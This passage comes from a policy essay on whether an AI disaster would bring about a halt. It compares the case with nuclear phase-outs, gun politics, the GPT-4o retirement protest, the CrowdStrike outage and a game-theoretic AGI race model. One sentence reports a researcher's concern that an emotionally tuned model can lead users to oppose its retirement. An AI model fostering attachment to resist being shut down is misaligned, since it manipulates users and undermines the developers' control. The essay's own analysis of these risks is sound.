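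Politics explains Germany's decision better, since the Fukushima disaster mainly restored an earlier decision. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new reactors and limited existing ones to about 32 years of operation. Merkel's coalition kept the ban but extended the reactors' lives by 8 to 14 years in October 2010, less than five months before the accident. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues point out in *Comparing electricity transitions* that even the reactors closed immediately after Fukushima fitted the 2002 schedule.

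Merkel also faced an important election about two weeks after the accident, in Baden-Württemberg. Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, argues that she needed to take away the Greens' best campaign issue. Her party still lost the state, which it had governed for 58 years. Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues (2020) put more weight on leaders changing their beliefs together, and argue that existing lines of conflict shaped how Canada, Germany and Japan responded. Schneider doubts that the leaders were sincere, because one of them, Markus Söder, later changed position several times before elections. Nobody can settle what Merkel privately believed, but in both accounts the outcome depended on politics that had developed before the disaster.

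However, substitutes had helped create those politics. Cherp and colleagues show that coal and nuclear power competed for the same customers in 1990s Germany, where demand for electricity had stopped growing. The Social Democrats had close ties to coal, and the Greens had allies in the new wind industry. Nuclear power's own coalition had also weakened. Siemens, which had helped build every German reactor, sold its reactor business in 2001. By contrast, Japan's nuclear industry involved about 10,000 companies and 80,000 jobs in 2010 and had no comparable competitor. A substitute makes a halt cheaper, and the people who sell it may also campaign for the halt.

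These cases support the hypothesis only as a claim that a lasting halt needs a substitute. The United States ordered no reactors to close in 2011, although it had plenty of cheap gas. Japan had a substitute it could use for years but didn't want to pay for indefinitely. Germany refused to keep its last three reactors during an energy crisis, but they supplied only about 6% of its electricity by then, so it is not a clear counterexample. No government in these cases maintained a long halt when nothing could replace what people had lost.

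### A simple model of when a halt is worthwhile

The following model is only an illustration. Let V be the yearly value of a service, and s the share of that value that substitutes can provide after subtracting their costs and any new harm they do. Let H be the yearly harm expected from the technology, and c the share of that harm that would remain after switching to the substitutes because they have the same fault.

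Value lost = V × (1 − s)

Harm averted = H × (1 − c)

A halt is worthwhile if the harm averted is greater than the value lost. If c is 1, the halt is useless however little it costs. The dollar figures below are invented.

| What the government halts | V | s | Value lost | H | c | Harm averted | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a fault of its own | $20bn | 95% | $1bn | $10bn | 0% | $10bn | Yes |
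| One model whose rivals share the fault | $20bn | 95% | $1bn | $10bn | 95% | $0.5bn | No |
| All advanced AI, now | $500bn | 40% | $300bn | $500bn | 5% | $475bn | Yes |
| All advanced AI, after five more years of use | $1,000bn | 30% | $700bn | $500bn | 5% | $475bn | No |

An expected harm of $500 billion could mean a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage. If the chance were 0.5%, a general halt would avert only about $238 billion of harm and would not be worth its cost even now. If the expected harm instead doubled from $500 billion over the five years, the later halt would avert $950 billion and be worth its higher cost. The answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. Money is also a poor measure of human extinction, and someone who takes that risk seriously may accept almost any economic loss to reduce it.

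A developer can fiercely resist a halt even when society can afford it. In the first row, society loses $1 billion because customers switch to other models, but the developer could lose all $20 billion of its sales, most of them to rivals.

Governments don't always follow this arithmetic. Germany's nuclear phase-out lasted even though it wasn't affordable in the model's sense. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion. At a yearly cost of €3–8 billion, the phase-out would break even if it prevented an accident of that size every 22 to 58 years. By 2011, there had been two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 940 years. The calculation leaves out nuclear waste and assumes German reactors have average accident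 risk, but the gap is very wide.

### One AI model and all the others

Most users lose little when a single AI model is withdrawn. In the June 2026 shutdown, customers could turn to GPT-5.5 the same evening. The substitutes were not perfect, since *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* notes that Anthropic's security project had used the technology to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

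The same similarity between models can leave the danger in place. Anthropic found that eight other models could write the exploit that had alarmed officials, so for that exploit c was close to 1. That does not prove the other models were equally dangerous in every way. But if a disaster came from a training method that all the leading developers use, switching customers to another model would not remove the cause, and would make things worse if the new supplier were less careful.

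The 737 MAX is therefore a reassuring precedent only for a fault confined to one product. After an AI disaster, investigators would have to establish whether other models shared the fault, and developers might not give them enough access to do so. A government that acted before they finished could easily withdraw a single model when its competitors had the same fault, or withdraw every model when only one company had made a mistake.

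The training ban that Barnett describes would be much less disruptive than switching off models already in use, because hospitals and other institutions don't yet depend on models that haven't been trained. But it would not address any danger from existing models, just as Germany's ban on new reactors did nothing about the 17 the country already had.

Switching off all advanced AI will probably become harder each year, because people lose the skills to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, reports on doctors at four Polish clinics. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may explain part of the drop, but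 it suggests that skills can fade within months.

Businesses also rebuild their work around AI. A firm that has stopped hiring junior programmers can't quickly replace an AI coding agent with experienced staff, even if it has the money. Japan could do without its reactors in 2011 because it still had other power plants and people who knew how to run them. Hospitals, banks and power companies could keep a similar reserve by training staff to work without AI and having them practice regularly. This would cost money every year, so a company that skipped it would have lower costs than one that didn't.

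Human workers are the main substitute for AI as a whole, so a general halt has some potential supporters. Unions and professional associations could play the part that the coal and wind industries played in Germany, since their members, who are also voters, would get work back. But if AI replaces many of these workers before a disaster happens, the organizations will have fewer members to campaign for a halt and fewer trained people to do the work.

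## Mass shootings and the mobilization of gun-rights supporters

People who would gain from halting a technology may campaign for a halt, but the threat of restriction can also lead those who would lose the technology to organize in its defense. Gun politics is the clearest case of this counter-mobilization, and American gun owners have been very successful at it. Mass shootings regularly lead to demands for stricter gun laws, yet in states with Republican legislatures they roughly double the number of new laws that loosen restrictions.

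### What state legislatures do after a shooting

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers the 20,409 gun bills introduced in all 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014 and the 3,199 gun laws the states enacted. It matches this record to 169 mass shootings, counting only attacks that killed at least four people, three or more of whom were not the attacker's relatives or partners, and excluding gang and drug killings.

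Nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting, so the researchers could treat the shootings almost as a natural experiment. They compared how gun legislation changed after a shooting in the state where it happened with how it changed in other states. They then estimated how much a shooting multiplied the number of gun bills the following year, controlling for each state's usual number of bills, its own trend and nationwide changes from year to year.

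A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of American gun deaths in the period, but the researchers estimate, very roughly, that each mass-shooting death had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

The effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
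|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, which could be chance |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, which could be chance |
| Laws that loosen restrictions | Up 115% | Down, which could be chance |
| Laws that tighten restrictions | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The 115% increase is from a small base and probably means about one extra loosening law per state. An average state enacted two or three gun laws a year, and the researchers could use only 37% of them, because the people they hired to judge whether each law loosened or tightened gun restrictions often disagreed or found that it did neither. The estimates for tightening laws are too imprecise to rule out an effect on them. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead legislatures controlled by either party to tighten their laws, but this result comes from only 11 cases.

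Pressure from gun owners may not explain all of the loosening, because some Republican legislators sincerely believe that more guns prevent shootings. The year after a shooting at a Texas high school, the state expanded a program that trains teachers to carry weapons, and one legislator argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns". The legislators already favored this solution, and the shooting gave them an occasion to enact it.

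### Buying before a ban

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama called for new gun laws, and gun sales rose sharply. *Firearms and accidental deaths* (Levine and McKnight, 2017) used federal background checks as a measure of sales and estimated that Americans bought 3 million more guns than usual over the following months.

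The timing suggests that buyers feared new laws. Levine and McKnight report in *The Law of Unintended Consequences* that Google searches about buying and cleaning guns jumped the week members of Congress introduced gun legislation and returned to normal after it failed in April. Sales rose sharply in states such as New Hampshire and West Virginia but not in California or Maryland.

The two economists estimate that gun accidents then killed about 60 additional people, including 20 children, the same number of children the gunman had killed at the school. Wellesley College's *Wellesley Faculty Find that a Jump in Gun Sales* (2017) puts the increase in accidental gun deaths at 27% overall and 64% among children. These deaths rose at the same time as gun sales and rose most where sales did, so coincidence is unlikely. But Security Magazine quotes the economists as cautioning that they can't tell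 how many deaths involved new guns and how many involved old ones that owners had taken out of storage. Levine told WGBH (2017) that introducing and discussing a gun law without enacting it brings only the harm caused by the discussion.

*Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* (Porfiri, Barak-Ventura and Ruiz Marín, 2020) tested whether people buy guns after shootings to protect themselves or because they expect new rules. It used data from 1999 to 2017 to measure how much knowing one trend improves a forecast of another. News coverage of gun control helped predict purchases in both strict and permissive states, but the shootings themselves did not. The same group's follow-up, *How advocacy groups on Twitter and media coverage*, found that coverage of violent crime also drove purchases, so self-protection probably plays some part.

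Most mass shootings don't set off a rush to buy guns. *A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events* examined more than 100 major shootings and found that purchases rose after 26 of them and fell after 22. Sandy Hook did set off a rush, partly because a newly reelected president was proposing to ban many semi-automatic rifles.

### How 45 senators stopped a popular bill

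The main proposal after Sandy Hook would have required background checks for sales at gun shows and over the internet. Its sponsors, the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey, both had "A" ratings from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97* records that the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor on April 17, 2013, but the measure needed 60 votes. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains that the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the measure and voted no only so that he could bring it back later, so it had 55 supporters and 45 opponents. A ban on assault weapons failed 40 to 60 the same day, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013).

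Obama said that 90% of Americans had supported the background checks and blamed an "intense minority of gun owners" for frightening senators (The White House, *President Obama Speaks on Common-Sense Measures to Reduce Gun Violence*). He said senators feared that these owners "would come after them in future elections" (PBS). Obama was not neutral, but the fear was reasonable, because many gun owners would vote on guns alone, while few of the 90% were likely to choose a senator on the basis of background checks.

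That commitment took decades to build. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe has traced how the NRA used its magazine to teach readers to see gun ownership, patriotism and self-reliance as part of who they were. The NRA claimed about 5 million members in 2013. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the NRA's membership, and that gun-rights supporters were more likely to write letters or give money.

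After Colorado passed laws in March 2013 requiring background checks and limiting the size of ammunition magazines, gun owners forced recall elections for two Democratic state senators. Both lost their seats that September, although the senators' side reported spending several times as much as the recall campaign. But the laws survived, and Democrats won both seats back the next year.

Gun owners were more powerful still because their allies could block legislation at several stages. Under the 60-vote rule, 41 senators were enough to block the background-check bill, and rural states with many gun owners have as many senators as California. If the bill had passed the Senate, it would have gone to a Republican-controlled House. Even after legislators enact a restriction, local officials may resist it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions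 against enforcing new gun laws.

Gun owners' political wins don't come from the public rallying to them after a shooting. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) examines 44 shootings between 2011 and 2021. After the most publicized ones, internet searches and social media posts increased on both sides, but petition signatures and political donations increased only for gun control. The data on gun-rights supporters are more limited, since one of the two gun-rights petitions had only 4,344 signatures and the donation figures leave out NRA membership dues. Even so, the study suggests that gun-rights supporters rely on an organization they built long before the shooting, while gun-control supporters have to turn a few weeks of outrage into votes.

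### When governments tightened gun laws anyway

| Attack | Deaths | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Dunblane, Scotland, March 1996 | 17 | Banned almost all private handguns through two laws in 1997 |
| Port Arthur, Australia, April 1996 | 35 | Agreed within 12 days to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, then bought back about 650,000 guns |
| Parkland, Florida, February 2018 | 17 | Raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let judges order the removal of guns from dangerous people |
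| Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, May 2022 | 31 | Passed a federal law with closer checks on buyers under 21 and money for state programs |

The British and Australian gun bans broke the coalitions that had protected the banned guns, and both bans have lasted. Neither country has a constitutional right to own guns, and both governments compensated owners. In Britain, only about one person in a thousand legally owned a handgun. Australia had far more gun owners, and Prime Minister John Howard had to win over the state governments, which controlled gun law. He led a conservative coalition that had just won a large majority, so angry rural gun owners had no major party to turn to.

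Florida's Republican governor, Rick Scott, signed the state's law about three weeks after the Parkland shooting. The legislature was still in session, surviving students were lobbying in the capitol, and Scott was preparing to run for the US Senate. The NRA sued the same day. But the law also paid for arming some school employees, and a year later the legislature let classroom teachers carry guns too.

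The federal law of 2022 passed the Senate with the support of 15 Republicans, only two of whom were up for reelection that November. Lawsuits and a financial scandal had weakened the NRA by then, and the negotiators had left out any ban on guns. Two days before President Biden signed the law, the Supreme Court expanded the right to carry a handgun in public, a victory for gun-rights supporters that far outweighed their modest defeat in Congress.

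In all four cases, politicians whom gun owners normally relied on supported the new law. This fits the finding that party control decides what happens after a shooting. A determined minority is much easier to overrule when its own party stops supporting it.

### Users who fought for a chatbot

Some AI users will already fight to keep a product. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

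*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days, though they came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about users' rights. Gun owners do something similar when they treat a limit on their own purchases as an attack on everyone's freedom.

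The protesters' success was temporary. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. A Chinese news article, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reports that about 30 people then held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. It also reports that by October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition and 472 had signed another asking OpenAI to release the model for anyone to preserve and study. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would be several hundred thousand people, so most GPT-4o users apparently signed neither petition.

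The protest suggests that one AI model cannot always easily replace another. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust in the model or a relationship with it, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. These users found GPT-5 a poor substitute, although it was newer and generally more capable.

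The campaigners had a shared identity, but little else that makes gun owners powerful. They had no large membership organization and no record of voting on the issue. No sympathetic institution could block the decision, because OpenAI could make it alone, and the campaigners couldn't keep a copy of the model. They were also opposing the company itself, but if a government ordered a shutdown, the company would be on the same side as its most attached users and could appeal to all of its users at once.

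In March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, the company urged its American users to call their representatives. So many called that they overwhelmed some offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and it became law in April. Still, TikTok had about 170 million American users, and President Trump, who credited the app with helping him win young voters, declined to enforce the ban before a new joint venture took over the US business in January 2026. An AI company's users might likewise fail to stop a law but give a president a reason not to enforce it.

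Attachment to AI models has continued beyond GPT-4o. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports similar complaints about a later model in November 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

### Developers who can keep a copy

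Many of the developers who work with open models, whose files anyone can download, regard free access to software as a matter of principle. In 2024, open-source developers campaigned against the California safety bill, arguing that it would make releasing open models legally risky. The governor eventually vetoed the bill.

Like gun owners, they can also stock up before a ban. A threat to prohibit open models would probably set off a rush of downloads, and nobody could later switch those copies off. Companies can hoard hardware too. Chinese technology firms reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023, when they expected tighter American export controls. Levine's warning about gun laws could therefore apply to AI. If governments debated a ban for months and then rejected it, they might leave more models and chips in private hands than if they had never proposed it. A government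 that wants to restrict either would do better to act quickly, as Australia did.

However, there are far fewer open-model developers than gun owners, and their interests differ from those of the largest AI companies. A halt that applied only to training at the biggest data centers would let most open-model developers continue their work.

### Money without a movement

Neither American party defends AI as Republicans defend gun rights. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, have both attacked the industry. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The Trump administration has generally favored light regulation, but it also shut down two of Anthropic's models. After an AI disaster, the industry could not count on one party to block restrictions.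 But if one party campaigned for a halt to AI development, the other might start defending AI and draw on its voters' resentment of the first party to do so.

For now, the coalition that protects AI consists mainly of firms. They can spend far more than the NRA ever could, but pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories in the 2026 elections, and the Colorado recalls show that committed voters can beat a better-funded opponent. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical issues that few voters follow, but loses much of this advantage when the public starts paying attention. Unlike gun owners, who remain powerful under public attention, AI companies would probably be at their weakest in the first weeks after a disaster, when everyone is watching.

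## Disasters that raise demand for the technology involved

AI companies would be politically weak just after a disaster, but their sales might rise. Americans bought millions of extra guns after Sandy Hook because they expected new restrictions. Two other motives could similarly raise demand for AI. People may buy more of a dangerous technology because it is the best available defense against the harm it does, or keep using it because they expect their rivals to.

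Rivalry alone can raise demand for a technology after it causes a disaster. On April 22, 1915, the German army released chlorine gas at Ypres in Belgium. British commanders condemned the attack, but five months later their own troops released chlorine at Loos. Using gas did not protect British soldiers from German gas, as masks did, but Britain would not leave the weapon to its enemy.

An AI model that can find a software flaw for an intruder can also find it for the software's owner. A cyberattack may therefore raise demand for such models as a defense, without producing the backlash that would make it an effective warning shot.

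### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of hacking. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

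An ordinary programming error, not AI, caused the CrowdStrike outage, but it is still a good test of whether customers abandon a protective technology that has harmed them, and very few did. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CrowdStrike's gross retention, the share of existing customers' subscription spending that it keeps, excluding any additional purchases, was over 97% in the first full quarter after the outage, down less than half a percentage point. The outage cost CrowdStrike $33.9 million that quarter, less than 1% of Parametrix's estimate of the damage.

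| Quarter ending in October | Yearly subscription revenue | Growth over the year | Amount added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.15bn | 35% | $223m |
| 2024 (after the outage) | $4.02bn | 27% | $153m |
| 2025 | $4.92bn | 23% | $265m |
| 2026 | $6.26bn | 27% | $419m |

The outage did slow the company's growth. Latka's *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year* reports that annual growth in existing customers' spending fell from 19% to 12%. CrowdStrike (2025) later reported that the subscription revenue it added in a quarter had risen 73% from a year earlier, but that earlier quarter was the weak one after the outage. Compared with 2023, the increase was only 19%.

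CrowdStrike's customers had reasons to stay. Hackers were still attacking them, and replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky. CrowdStrike also offered discounts, which it said led to longer contracts and wider use of its products. So customers can end up depending more on a company after a disaster, even if the disaster didn't make anyone want its product more.

### Attacks and security sales in autumn 2026

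AI-assisted hacking is a closer test, because the hazard and the proposed remedy use the same technology. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such attacks increase since September. The attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

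Security companies were doing very well at the time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike added 58% more subscription revenue in the quarter to October than it had a year before. In November the company agreed to buy Zscaler, which controls what people and programs can connect to on a network. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) calls the purchase the largest in cybersecurity history.

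These figures do not show that the attacks caused the sales. Attacks had been increasing for at most two months of the quarter, and CrowdStrike's sales had sped up earlier. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) reported a record first quarter, which its chief executive called "the Mythos moment" after Anthropic's model. Evidence that AI could hack well may have frightened buyers before the attacks increased. But CrowdStrike also credited a flexible contract that encouraged customers to buy more of its products together.

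Some of the new spending was on securing AI itself rather than using AI for security. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, explains that CrowdStrike wants to control where its customers' AI agents can go on a network. Its chief executive said that a product for securing such agents had passed $100 million in yearly subscriptions within its first year, according to 24/7 Wall St. The buyers presumably had AI agents already or planned to use them, and paying to make those agents safer leaves them with one less reason to give them up.

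*Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responds to the danger by calling for urgent investment in resilience. This is weak evidence of what ministers would do after a disaster, because the NCSC advises organizations on security and does not decide which AI models companies may sell.

### Do defenders need the same AI as attackers?

When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude, it argued that developers should keep building such models because the abilities the attackers had used also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

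This argument is strongest when attackers would have capable AI whatever the defenders did. That was largely true in autumn 2026, since no company can switch off an open model that hackers have downloaded. It also works well for finding flaws in software, because a developer who finds one first can repair it. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month.

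Protecting a live network is harder. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that an attacker's AI agent can tell whether a break-in has worked, but a defender's agent has no equally clear sign of success (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a mistaken defense can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step. The CrowdStrike outage is an extreme example of a mistaken defense. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing threat reports, although his agency is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

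Ordinary security is also a partial substitute for AI. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses exploited that autumn were new, so better maintenance would probably have stopped many of the attacks.

Even where Anthropic is right, its argument does not justify selling the most capable models to everyone. A government could let selected defenders use a model that the public cannot, as the US government did with Mythos 5 in late June. And if every country halted training, defenders would have less need for stronger models because attackers would not get them either.

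If attacks kept succeeding, people might stop believing that AI makes them safer, but they could still buy AI defenses. Suppose 100 serious attacks succeed each year before hackers have AI, 300 succeed once they do, and AI defenses reduce this to 150. Each company has good reason to buy the defenses, which halve its risk. Voters could still fairly complain that AI had led to 50% more successful attacks. Sales would fall only if the defenses stopped making a difference, and halting AI would help only if it also prevented attackers from using it.

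A misaligned AI system would be a harder problem for Anthropic's argument, because a defending system trained with the same methods might have the same fault.

### A race that a worse disaster does not slow

Rivalry can keep a technology in use even when it protects nobody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, models two players, such as the United States and China, who are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can. If one player waits, the other deploys first. The payoffs are:

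First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, and I is the cost of deploying it. D is the loss each player suffers in a disaster. S, which Tan assumes is close to zero, is the second mover's share of the prize.

Both payoffs include the expected cost of a disaster, (1 − π)D, because a failure would hurt both players equally. It cancels out when a player compares them, so going first is better whenever:

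(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose V is 50, I is 10, S is 0, and a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe.

| What the player believes | Payoff from going first | Payoff from going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is 300, and the rival is equally careful | −30 | −60 | 30 |
| D is 600, and the rival is equally careful | −90 | −120 | 30 |
| D is 300, and the rival's system is only 60% likely to be safe | −30 | −120 | 90 |
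| D is 600, and the rival's system is only 60% likely to be safe | −90 | −240 | 150 |

Both players would be better off at 0, with neither deploying, but neither can bring that about alone. If they trusted each other's safety work as much as their own, a warning shot that made them double their estimate of D would not change the advantage of going first. If each thought the other was less careful, the same warning would speed up the race. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way, as keeping AGI out of less responsible hands.

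Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. The payoff from waiting is then about 0 no matter how destructive a war would be, and a larger D makes a first strike less attractive.

A penalty that only the first mover pays would also make waiting more attractive. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D, charged if the system proves unsafe, would make the first mover account for the harm to both players. Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He thinks even a smaller deposit would help, especially against disasters that society could survive.

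The deposit could be much smaller than 2D. If D is 300, a 20% chance of paying a penalty of 600 has an expected cost of 120. Losing a deposit of 120 for certain would deter Tan's players just as well, because they care only about averages. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies after a disaster, but no authority could impose it on both the United States and China.

### Weaknesses of the race model

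The race depends heavily on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. In the first row of the table, going first would be slightly worse than waiting if the second mover received 40% of the prize. The AI market of 2026 had room for several leading developers. AGI might be different if it gave one country a decisive military advantage, but that is only an assumption in the model.

The cancellation also requires a disaster that hurts both players equally. Human extinction may do that, but a smaller disaster usually hurts the company responsible more than its rivals. Uber lost its self-driving business after the Tempe crash, while Waymo kept expanding. A developer that expected to suffer most from its own failure would have a reason to wait.

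Tan does not consider that a warning shot might also convince players that AGI is less likely to be safe. This belief would reduce the advantage of going first, but only slowly. In the first row of the table, going first would remain better until the chance of safety fell below 20%.

For the politics of a disaster, the most important assumption in Tan's model is that the players never change. Voters cannot replace a leader, and a government cannot take the decision away from a company. Tan argues that adding more players would not alter his result, but a disaster could change who makes the decision or which choices they have. If both countries enforced a halt, waiting would no longer mean letting the other deploy first, and the harm from a disaster would matter again, as it does in nuclear deterrence. Using an earlier model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute,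 found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of going first. Tan replies that their players have not started racing yet, whereas his have.

### Why demand for thalidomide collapsed

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It seemed safer than older sedatives because an overdose rarely killed anyone. But it caused severe birth defects, including missing and shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, soon after a pediatrician warned the company of the connection.

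Because companies took thalidomide off the market, sales don't show exactly how far demand fell. But pregnant women had strong reasons to refuse it. They could avoid the danger by not taking the drug, which offered no protection against the harm it caused. Refusing it gave nobody else an advantage, and other sedatives were available. Demand returned among patients with fewer alternatives. In 1998, American regulators approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent use during pregnancy, and they later approved it for a blood cancer.

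A fall in demand can also be brief. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from about 35% to 8%. The manufacturer then introduced packaging that reveals tampering, and Tylenol regained most of its lost share within a year.

| Disaster | Could people avoid the harm by giving up the product? | Did the product protect them? | Would a rival gain if they gave it up? | Demand afterward |
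|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Yes | No | No | Collapsed |
| Tylenol poisonings | Yes | No | No | Fell, then recovered |
| Gas attack at Ypres | No | No | Yes | Rose |
| CrowdStrike outage | Yes | Yes, against hackers | Yes, the hackers | Grew more slowly, then recovered |
| AI-assisted hacking in 2026 | No | Partly | Yes, the hackers | Security sales rose, but the cause is unclear |

AI disasters could follow either pattern. If a chatbot gave thousands of users dangerous medical advice, people could protect themselves by not using it, as they could with thalidomide, though many might switch to another chatbot. If hackers used AI to shut down a power grid, customers would lose electricity whether or not they used AI. To prevent another attack, the grid's operators might then buy more AI, possibly from the company whose model the hackers had used.

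## Post-crisis reforms that leave the industry intact

Governments often respond to a disaster with a law that places real duties on an industry but leaves the same firms in business. The coalition protecting the industry loses a political fight without breaking. This happened with American banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08, nuclear plants after Three Mile Island, and oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez spill. All three industries became safer, though the rules took years to put in place and some later weakened.

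### From public anger to technical rules

Congress rarely settles the details of a reform. It passes a law while the public is angry, then leaves agencies to write the rules on what companies may do. By the time the agencies reach the definitions and exemptions, most voters have stopped paying attention.

Rule-writing is usually quiet politics, meaning politics that the public doesn't follow. Companies do well in quiet politics partly because officials defer to their expertise, as Culpepper explains in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). Officials often give technical questions to expert committees, and many of the members are company managers or people companies chose.

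This advantage shrinks when companies disagree. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would make large banks restructure, each bank argued for terms that suited its own business, which let the government play them off against one another.

New rules also tend to cost small companies proportionately more. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Established firms that once opposed a rule may come to value it for keeping competitors out, unless it exempts small companies, as many banking rules do.

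Reforms can also erode after the rules are in place. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, point out that a safer financial system benefits everybody a little, so few people organize to defend it, while banks that would profit from weaker rules keep asking for them. Congress can also underfund an agency without repealing anything.

Reforms last longer when they dismantle the institutions behind the old policy. The 1978 law that deregulated American airlines also abolished the agency that had protected them from competition. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change how Congress passes tax bills, and lobbyists gradually won new loopholes.

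Public inattention can also help preserve a law. *How long do policy changes matter?*, which summarizes research mainly on US state referendums, argues that policies persist because interest declines after the vote. A law may therefore go unrepealed for decades while officials weaken the rules that implement it.

### Banks after the financial crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, was the main American response to the crisis. It called for 398 rules. One of them, the Volcker Rule, bars banks from most trading for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds.

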